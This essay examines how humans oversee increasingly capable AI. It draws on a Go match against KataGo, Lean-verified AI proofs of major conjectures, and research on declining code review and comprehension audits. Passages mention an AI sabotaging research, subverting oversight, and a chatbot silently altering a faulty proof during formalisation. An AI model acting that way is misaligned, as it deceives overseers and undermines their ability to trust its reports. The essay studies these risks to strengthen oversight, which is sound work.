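Shin had a head start of 18.5 points, and his net loss was 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. The first game has no final margin because he resigned, but he must have lost the whole head start, since the rules allowed him to resign only if he was at least 30 points behind on the board or had lost a large group.

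These are net figures because KataGo makes small mistakes too. For example, if it gave away 3 points in the third game, Shin gave away 10, for a net loss of 7. Cheon (2026), in *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*, reports that the game lasted 221 moves, of which Shin would have played 110. His net loss was therefore about 0.06 points per move.

Black's advantage from moving first without komi is also about 7 points. Morse doesn't believe this advantage alone would let Shin hold KataGo to a close result, despite noting that the third game, taken literally, suggests it would. Shin was far ahead in that game, so he could deliberately give up some points to keep the position simple. Without a head start, he would have to contest every point and accept the complications he avoided.

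An engine's estimated win rate would have been a poor guide to Shin's chances. Guancha's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) puts his win rate at the start of the third game at 99%, which means KataGo would almost never lose such a lead to another KataGo. Human professionals usually do lose it. Morse says the Chinese engine FineArt wins about 90% of its online games against them at the same handicap, and perhaps slightly less against the very best. An overseer could similarly overestimate a plan's chance of success if people will carry it out but the AI's estimate assumes that the AI will.

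### What three games can show

If Shin's chance of winning each game had been 10%, as it is for professionals against FineArt, he would have had about a 3% chance of winning at least two of three. If it had been 15%, his chance of winning at least two would have been 6%. He therefore probably had a better chance against KataGo than most professionals have against FineArt.

The comparison can't show why. The FineArt games are casual and give each side a minute per move, while Shin had five hours and was playing for a large prize. The engines also differ, and FineArt may play better when giving a handicap than KataGo does with its handicap mode off. Shin is also much stronger than the average professional. According to the Yangcheng Evening News, before the match he had never beaten an AI in practice with a two-stone handicap, only with three stones. His practice probably included far more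 games than the match, but the conditions are unknown.

Three games also leave Shin's true chance of winning very uncertain. If the chance was the same in each game, a 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 9% to 99%. It may have differed between games, since he changed his approach after the first. The results suggest that two stones is roughly the handicap he needs under these conditions, but they don't show that he is now the favourite.

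The match also can't show how much the gap has narrowed since 2016, because nobody played this version of KataGo at two stones then. Other evidence, including the rise in professionals' decision quality, suggests that humans have improved. Lee Sedol, who retired in 2019, said in September 2026 that he would now need handicap stones against Shin. Jang (2026) reports in *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* that Lee attributed this mainly to AI's enormous progress. Lee may be modest or out of practice, but a former champion has little reason to invent such a difference. Engines also improved over this period, so the gap may not have narrowed even if humans became stronger.

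The sponsors want to repeat the match every year, which could produce a useful series of measurements. But Morse says they plan to make KataGo stronger each time, perhaps by letting it think during the human's turns or by switching on the handicap mode. If the human then loses, it will be unclear whether the loss was due to a wider gap or to the new settings. The sponsors could solve this by also having the player face the 2026 version under the 2026 rules.

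### Reading and judging

Go players distinguish reading, which is working out where a sequence of moves leads, from judgement, which is deciding how good the resulting position is. Morse thinks Shin read at least as well as KataGo in all three games but judged positions far less accurately. For example, Shin might read two very different lines to the end and find that he is ahead by seven to nine points in both. Morse thinks no human can reliably tell which is better.

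This is one expert's opinion, and nobody measured either skill. But Shin said something similar in 2019, when he was 18 and had just lost to HanDol, an engine made by a South Korean games company. Aju News quotes him as saying there was "a big difference in judgment".

Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI*, an unsigned blog post, argues almost the opposite, that KataGo's advantage is largest in fights, where calculation matters most, and smaller in quiet positions that depend on judgement. Shin's results seem to support this, since he lost the game in which he started a fight and won the most peaceful one by the largest margin. Morse agrees that a human who fights an engine has usually lost already.

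But fights require judgement as well as reading, because they can end in many ways and a player has to value each outcome to choose which to aim for. On a simpler board, Shin could get much further by counting territory. The match therefore fits both explanations. Researchers could tell them apart by testing professionals without an engine, both on who is ahead in an unsettled position and on whether a group of stones can survive, which has a provable answer.

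The difference matters for oversight because reading resembles a bounded check, in which a person can follow the sequence, try each reply and see whether it works. Judging the final position is usually unbounded. If Morse is right, after ten years of study the best human player matches the machine at reading but is still far behind at judging positions, which is harder to check. An overseer with the same gap could confirm every step of an AI's plan and still approve the worse of two plans.

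Judgement may also be harder to learn from an engine, because it evaluates positions only in numbers. Humans such as Morse instead count the territory that is already secure, then estimate how much each side's strong stones will gain elsewhere. If Black needs 30 more points from those stones to win, a strong player has to sense whether 30 is realistic. The player can use KataGo's number to correct that guess, but the number comes without an explanation.

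Poor judgement is also hard to notice because the errors are so small. Morse says engines beat humans mostly because the humans lose a fraction of a point many times over. In the third game, Morse saw no move by Shin worth calling a mistake, yet Shin's moves lost 7 points in total. An overseer who waits for a clear error would miss an AI whose decisions are all slightly worse than they should be.

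Overseers can also see errors that aren't there. While studying a game KataGo played against itself, Morse thought the engine had overlooked a clever move about 50 moves ahead. Its records showed that it had found the move and chosen that line anyway, because the line was the most complicated way to try to avoid losing by a point.

Shin's solution was to give up points for positions he could judge. An organisation could similarly choose a somewhat less effective plan from an AI because its staff can evaluate it. However, Shin had a margin of 18 points, and a company may feel that it has no such margin if its competitors accept the more complicated plan.

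### A model of the gap over time

Whether human learning can keep up depends on how quickly both sides improve. A simple model illustrates this, with invented numbers. Let *G* be the gap between the AI and the best humans in Elo rating points. The AI improves by *r* points a year, and humans close a fraction *k* of the gap a year by learning from it:

change in *G* per year = *r* − *kG*

Humans gain more when they are further behind, since there is more to learn. The gap stops changing when their yearly gain, *kG*, equals the AI's, *r*. This happens at

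*G* = *r*/*k*

If *r* is 100 and *k* is 0.2, the gap settles at 500 points. Humans then improve as fast as the AI, by 100 points a year, but would still score about 5% against it in even games.

If the AI stops improving, humans close the same fraction of the gap every year, so it halves about every 3.5 years (ln 2/*k*). A gap of 500 points would shrink to about 68 in ten years. If the AI's yearly improvement keeps growing, the gap grows too. For example, if *r* starts at 100 and rises by 20 each year, the gap grows from 500 to about 1,070 points in ten years, even though humans learn faster each year.

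The value of *k* matters as much as *r*, and 0.2 is probably too optimistic for Go. Live in the Future gives Shin's rating as 3,697 and Lee Sedol's in 2016 as about 3,540, so the best human rating rose by about 16 points a year. With *k* at 0.2, that gain implies a gap of 80 points, and Shin would score 39% against KataGo in even games. But the same post quotes him saying that beating AI on even terms is currently impossible.

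These ratings are rough evidence at best, because a rating compares a player only with the opponents of the time. Lee's remark about needing a handicap suggests a larger improvement than the ratings do. But *k* could easily be several times smaller than 0.2. If it were 0.05, the gap in the first example would settle at 2,000 points and take 14 years to halve after the AI stopped improving.

The model also assumes that people can eventually learn everything the AI knows. Suppose instead that they can never learn 30% of each year's improvement. If the AI gains 100 points a year, the gap from the 70 teachable points settles at 70/0.2 = 350 points. The other 30 points are added to the gap permanently each year, so the total never settles while the AI improves. After ten years, these unteachable points add up to 300, and that gap would remain even if the AI stopped improving and humans studied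 forever.

Nobody knows how much of an engine's play can't be taught to humans. Lee said that a player who understands three of every ten moves an AI plays can be among the top professionals. If that is right, most professionals still don't understand most of the moves engines play. They may learn some of them later, and Lee also said that players' understanding has improved a great deal over years of study.

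A fixed *k* is another simplification. If people learn best from an AI whose answers they can partly judge, *k* will fall as the gap widens, and a large enough gap may keep growing. Each generation of people also has to learn the game from scratch, whereas a new engine can start from the old one's network. And a much weaker player may still recognise certain errors, so a gap in rating isn't the same as a gap in the ability to oversee.

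### Whether engines are near a ceiling

In Go, *r* may eventually fall close to zero, because nobody can play better than perfectly. Morse is fairly confident that KataGo is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, and suggests less confidently that the gap is 7 or 8 points. When KataGo plays itself or another top engine, the lead barely moves, whereas in human games it swings as players make mistakes.

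Small swings in the score are some evidence of good play, but they can't reveal a mistake that both players share. If two engines overestimate the same position, neither will exploit the error, and the score they display won't move. KataGo's weakness with encircled groups had gone unnoticed in this way. KataGo Books reports that a deeper search corrected several errors in KataGo's real-time judgement even on a 7-by-7 board, where the game is far simpler. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, an older post about KataGo's training, describes a famous problem that engines of the time almost completely failed to handle because its shapes were so unusual.

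These examples are consistent with Morse's estimate, which is about typical games. An engine can be within a few points of perfect on average and still be badly wrong in rare positions. The ceiling would help humans learn to play well but wouldn't guarantee that they learn to recognise the engine's worst mistakes.

### What Go players had that other overseers lack

The rules of Go haven't changed since AlphaGo, so a principle a professional learned from an engine in 2018 can still be useful. In many jobs, the task changes. A reviewer of AI-written software has to keep up with new languages and new kinds of attack, and some of what the reviewer learned from last year's AI will be out of date. Most fields also have no known limit close to current performance, so we have no particular reason to expect *r* to fall.

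Professionals could also study the program they would play, because KataGo is free. Shin spent over a month preparing his strategy for the second game, according to Jeong's *알파고 이후 10년, 다시 만나는 인공지능과 인간* (2026). Companies often keep their most capable AI models closed, so an overseer may be able to question such a model but not inspect it or keep using the old version after the company replaces it.

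Results in Go are clear and arrive quickly, unlike those of most long-term plans. Shin knew within hours that his plan for the first game had failed, and he had a better one two days later. Without such feedback, people can't easily tell whether they have learned good judgement from an AI or just learned to agree with it.

Finally, Shin reportedly spends more than ten hours a day with AI, and has done little but play Go since childhood. Few overseers could study that much, because they also have to oversee. Even with all these advantages, the best player in the world needed a head start of about 18 points.

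## Mathematics and AI research, where output outgrows human reading

A game of Go lasts about 200 moves, so a professional who studies an engine can at least look at everything it plays. In mathematics and AI research, AI now produces more than experts have time to read. Mathematicians can still verify a result, because a computer can check a proof that nobody understands. AI researchers have no equivalent for most of their work, so somebody has to judge whether a new training method is safe or whether an experiment shows what it seems to show.

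### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that there was no paper, only code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The code was about 17 million lines long. Alpöge said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

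Lean works with formal proofs, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes as proofs checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code without errors and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

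The original code is too long for anyone to sensibly read. At five seconds a line, eight hours a day, it would take about 2,950 working days, or nearly 12 years. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable edition of about 300,000, so shorter code evidently isn't always more readable. At the same speed, the two editions would take 13 and 52 working days.

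Rubinstein ran the checks on both proofs and began a written guide, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By November 22 it was 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which puts an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and from two estimates that Rubinstein proves using published theorems. Rubinstein reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms but proves none of them outright. The Lean proof has no such gaps, because it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, but a mathematician who read the whole guide would still have to take the main inequality on trust.

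The mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results released on the same day by how "digested" they were, and put the Riemann proof last (Tao 2026, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). A result about the Euler equations of fluid flow came first because its authors had written a proof that people can read. A similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations came second because its strategy was clear but the paper still needed work. On a very early look, the Riemann proof seemed to draw on the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large web of links between number theory and other fields. Tao expected digestion to take some time, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years, according to Torres.

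Making AI-assisted proofs readable has taken human work. When Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released earlier results on fluids in September, Tao (2026) noted that the two had spent weeks reworking arguments produced with significant AI input into an acceptable form. Buckmaster then explained some of the key ideas to Tao over the phone. So far nobody seems able to give a similar explanation of the whole Riemann proof.

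### How Tao digested a counterexample

In July 2026, Tao worked out why a much smaller AI result was true. The result concerned the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. These maps calculate a point's new coordinates from its old ones using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches space around each point. If it is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture said that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart they are. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* notes that well-known mathematicians had claimed proofs of the conjecture, each with a subtle error.

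On July 20, Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with Isabelle, another proof checker, but a person can check it too. The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). For example, the third coordinate of the result is

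2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

At (1, −3/2, 13/2) this gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as it should.

Somebody who finishes this calculation knows that the conjecture is false but not why. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) explains that the determinant could have contained 1,329 terms that vary from point to point, but they all cancel. He writes that this appears to be a "massive miracle" and that a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map.

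Tao tried to explain the example with as few lucky coincidences as possible by splitting it into three requirements. The map must merge some distant points, keep neighbouring points apart, and start from ordinary three-dimensional space.

The map that sends a linear polynomial *L* and a quadratic polynomial *Q* to their product meets the requirement to merge distant points. If the product is (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3), then *L* could be *t* − 1, *t* − 2 or *t* − 3, with *Q* the product of the other two factors. Three different pairs give the same product, which is why the AI's map sends three points to the same place.

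Neighbouring pairs have different products as long as *L* and *Q* have no root in common. Someone who sees only the product, but knows that the root of *L* was close to 1, can tell that *L* was *t* − 1. To rule out a common root, Tao requires the resultant of *L* and *Q*, a number that is zero exactly when they share a root, to equal 1. This also rules out the trivial change of doubling *L* and halving *Q*, which leaves the product the same.

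The pairs that remain form a four-dimensional space, so Tao cuts it down to three dimensions by allowing only some of the products. Apart from symmetries, there are three kinds of cut, and only one leaves a space that a polynomial change of coordinates turns into ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves by calculation that this cut works. The delicate part reduces to the equations *bc* = 1 and *b*²*c* = 1, which have only one solution, *b* = *c* = 1, although a general theorem allows up to six. Written in coordinates, the result is the AI's map, up to trivial changes of variable.

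Tao admits he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why this particular cut works. Still, a reader who follows the argument is left with one well-defined puzzle instead of more than a thousand unexplained cancellations, and knows which parts of the construction they could vary to look for other counterexamples. Like a Go player who learns that a move works only because of one nearby stone, the reader has learned a condition that the answer depends on, as well as the answer itself.

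The conditions for understanding the counterexample were unusually good. It fits on three lines, someone else had already posted a geometric explanation, and Tao is one of the world's leading mathematicians. In the full post, published on his blog What's new a day after the announcement, Tao says he used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. The result was already certain by then, so Tao's understanding did not make the counterexample safer to accept, but it gave mathematicians something to build on.

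That is much of what they want from a proof. In early September, while the Navier–Stokes problem was still open, Tao (2026) pointed out that a solution would do little for practical work such as weather prediction. The hope was that solving it would lead to further progress in the field, and Tao worried that a mainly AI-generated solution could ruin the problem as a source of that progress.

### What a certificate leaves out

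Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers if *n* is at least 3. Someone might write this in Lean for all natural numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept this false statement but reject any proof of it. A different mistake could make a hard theorem trivially true, and Lean would then accept an easy proof.

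The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Other theorems and conjectures are much harder to state formally. A recent formal version of the Hodge conjecture relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions.

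The Lean code that comes with a paper sometimes proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, which took its models about three hours each on average. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did, but a reader who sees a paper next to a folder of checked code could easily assume it does.

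The written argument can also be wrong when the formal one is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot silently used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean verified the result.

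Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof from September. In one lemma, the paper states a bound that uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five. They say that the Lean check doesn't verify the paper's version, but not that this version is false. This matters most to people who want to learn from the proof, because they will study the paper for its readability, and no machine has checked it.

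In the essay *Proofs and Prompts*, Benjamin Friedman says he believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". That is fair, but a proof checker is easier to test than most authorities, because anyone can run it and several teams have rewritten it. In mathematics, the oversight capability gap has therefore shrunk to a few specific jobs, mainly reading definitions and statements. These jobs need experts, who can read only a limited number of definitions. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues are generally optimistic about AI, but in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) they warn that formalising everything as quickly as possible would probably do lasting damage.

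### More code and no more attention

A machine can check a few results in AI research almost as cleanly. If an agent rewrites a program to run faster, a test can compare the old and new outputs. But no program can confirm that a new dataset won't make a model less honest, or that an experiment supports the conclusion its author drew from it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, known as roon, said they had no real choice but to have a second copy of the model read the first one's output,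 and that people were still reading the code one or two model generations earlier. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, which by its definition means that a person supervises and approves the output but doesn't have to understand it.

These are remarks by individuals and a company's own estimates. Bodkin and colleagues looked for broader evidence in public GitHub code from 224 organisations that work on AI. They studied pull requests, which are proposed changes that other people can review before they become part of the program. From early 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. But human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their 2024 level for those changes, and to 36% for changes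 with detectable AI use.

Together, these figures suggest that reviewers are giving about as much attention as before but spreading it over far more code, which fits the volume argument well. If contributors write 2.8 times as much code and each line receives 46% as many comments, total comments per contributor have risen by about 30%. The figures for AI users give a rise of about 10%. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with an average from a somewhat different group.

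Comments are a crude measure of attention, though. AI tends to write long-winded code, and a reviewer may have no more to say about 300 lines than about 100 that do the same thing. Automated reviewers may also catch small problems before a person sees them. People were typically about eight percentage points less likely to review AI-assisted changes than other changes, but that difference disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. The clearest sign of neglect comes from 42 accounts that use automation tools to submit changes in bulk. People reviewed roughly half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026, or about 40% when comparing only the same repositories.

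The volume of AI output at first creates only an oversight gap, but Chan and colleagues describe how a capability gap could follow. Researchers who no longer work hands-on may lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to spot errors. In a small example from Shen and Tamkin, programmers learned less about a new library when AI wrote the code. After a few years of skimming AI output, researchers might miss errors even if they had more time to check.

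### An oral examination for researchers

Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to test whether the people responsible for a piece of AI research understand it. They compare it to a thesis defense.

The auditors are technical experts, preferably from outside the company, who spend months there with access to its code, experiments and plans. They audit *contributions*, which are pieces of work that change the company's products or beliefs, such as a finished experiment and its conclusions or a change to how the company trains its models. Hundreds of AI agents may have done the work, but the people who directed it and accepted the results are responsible for all of it. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as very little human review.

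They study the contribution without telling the team, then arrange a meeting soon enough that nobody has time to catch up on work they hadn't understood. For up to about 90 minutes, they ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and how it has changed. Team members may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse anything or compose answers. Team members must also say when an answer relies on something they learned after finishing the work. For each important aspect, at least one team member must be able to answer questions, but no single person has to know everything.

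How much they need to know depends on the subject:

| Required depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Architecture and design, how the code behaves, how the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Key findings, analysis of the results |
| Limited | Model internals and the root causes of a model's behaviour |

The team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes certain gaps, or fail. It fails if it has even one critical gap. The company must then stop developing the contribution and pause every release that depends on it, including internal ones, until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit loses its permission to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. A team can appeal, but the halt stays in place during the appeal. If a team doesn't turn up in time, its work stops until it does.

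To decide how many audits are enough, Bodkin and colleagues calculate the chance of finding at least one failure. If a share *f* of contributions would fail and the auditors pick *n* at random, that chance is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a quarter of contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits. A clean record is weak evidence, since a company that passes 17 random audits in a row could still have a failure rate of up to about 16%, at 95% confidence. And if an AI had deliberately sabotaged one contribution in 1,000, 17 random audits would have less than a 2% chance of including a sabotaged one. The audits are meant to detect whether a company has generally stopped understanding its own work, and they are much better at that than at finding a single bad change.

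### A threshold and a set of gauges

The audits build on a proposal by Lin and co-authors (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues summarise. Human understanding declines as automation increases, and Lin and co-authors suggest that oversight becomes empty once understanding falls below a critical level, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. They would use regular unaided checks to test whether people are still above it, and have the institution act if they aren't.

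A threshold makes it easier for an organisation to decide when to act, but a sharp one may not exist. An overseer's chance of catching errors may decline gradually, as it seems to in most of the experiments with doctors and students. The pass mark in a comprehension audit would then be a reasonable agreed line, like the pass mark in a driving test, rather than a point where oversight suddenly fails.

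Chan and colleagues propose metrics for tracking oversight without setting any such line. Companies could most easily record how often they use AI for high-stakes decisions, how researchers divide their time, and what they permit AI systems to do. Counting the times an AI has tried to subvert the research process takes somewhat more effort. The most laborious metric requires examining past defects to see how much human and automated review each one received, how serious it was, and how long it went unnoticed. Chan and colleagues say the metrics work best in combination. For example, it would be worrying if a company relied on AI for more high-stakes decisions while defects in AI-generated work were increasing.

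Bodkin and colleagues rightly object that such metrics often arrive late and that nobody has said which metric values should stop development. But of these measures, only the review of past defects shows directly whether people catch errors, which is probably why it is also the most expensive.

### Would the audits work?

Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at an AI company, so its costs are uncertain. Suppose each of 17 meetings a quarter takes 90 minutes and involves four researchers and two auditors. That is 153 person-hours, which is trivial for a large company. The preparation would take much longer, because the auditors have to understand work that the company's own researchers may not. Few people can do that, and AI companies are competing to hire them. A halt could cost far more than all the meetings if it delayed a new model.

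Teams could try to cheat by having an AI write a briefing on every contribution and studying it the evening before the meeting. Short notice and follow-up questions that depart from the agenda make this harder. Bodkin and colleagues also want audits to have no effect on performance reviews, so that people have less reason to hide what they don't know. Researchers who routinely read such briefings while they work are less clearly cheating, and they would know more than they do now. But they would be learning the AI's account of its own work, and could pass by repeating an error that the AI had made in both the code and the briefing. The auditors would notice only if they had studied the code independently.

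Competitive pressure is a more serious threat. A company that halts a release because its staff can't explain it may fall behind a competitor that doesn't check whether its staff can. Bodkin and colleagues accept that companies might weaken the audits for this reason, and they consider external mandates on all competitors the strongest remedy. They also point out that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, although neither commitment includes testing whether staff understand their work. The auditors also have a conflict of interest if the company they examine pays them or can end their access.

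Even an honest audit might measure the wrong thing. Bodkin and colleagues cite research in which software had fewer defects after release when more people had taken part in reviewing it, and an experiment in which people checked automated advice more carefully when they felt accountable for the decision. Neither shows that people who can explain a system catch more of an AI's errors. A team might describe its training method perfectly and still overlook one wrong line. The lowest tier is also a limitation, because researchers don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does. Nobody in the industry can explain this, but some of the most dangerous errors could be there.

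Bodkin and colleagues suggest comparing audit grades with signals that are easier to collect, such as the number of review comments. That would show whether comments predict grades, but it wouldn't test whether teams with better grades catch more errors. Chan and colleagues describe a better method for this, which they call oversight red-teaming. An organisation directs an AI to subvert its research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, and checks whether its oversight would detect this. A company could plant harmless errors in the work of 40 teams, record which teams found them, and then audit all 40. If the teams with good grades hadn't found more errors than the others, the company would have little reason to stop a release over a bad grade.

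### The case for automated reviewers

Some researchers would have AI, rather than humans, check AI's output. Bodkin and colleagues mention a research agenda by Lu and co-authors and a startup called Recursive, both of which aim to automate AI research without human inspection. Both groups concede that making this safe is an unsolved problem.

Perhaps the best evidence for automated review comes from mathematics. On the day of the Riemann announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, 940 pages long and written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, too little time for a human to read 940 pages of new number theory, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of different AI models.

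Bastounis and colleagues had a similar experience. A chatbot took 3 minutes and 24 seconds to find the mismatch between four and five derivatives in OpenAI's proof, and located it in both the paper and the code. However, they had told it which lemma worried them, which narrowed the search.

Chan and colleagues add general reasons for optimism. AI agents leave detailed logs, companies can monitor them continuously in ways human workers wouldn't tolerate, and automated tools may eventually oversee research better or more cheaply than humans do. They also draw an analogy with programming languages. Most programmers stopped writing the low-level instructions that a processor executes, but they now build more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend.

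The analogy is imperfect because a compiler, which translates a program into those instructions, follows fixed rules and rarely has bugs, whereas an AI model has no such rules. A second copy of the same model is also likely to share its mistakes, just as a second copy of KataGo would have rated its encircled group as safe. Bodkin and colleagues accept AI review as an addition to human understanding but not as a replacement, because nobody has shown that it is adequate.

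If an AI reviewer reports an error on page 412, a mathematician can check that page, but if it reports no errors in 940 pages, the mathematician has to trust it or read them all. Lean avoids this problem because its verdict rests on a fixed set of rules that several independent programs can apply. In AI research, automated reviewers can already do a lot of useful work by finding errors that people then confirm. It is harder to know whether to trust them on the much larger amount of work in which they find no errors.
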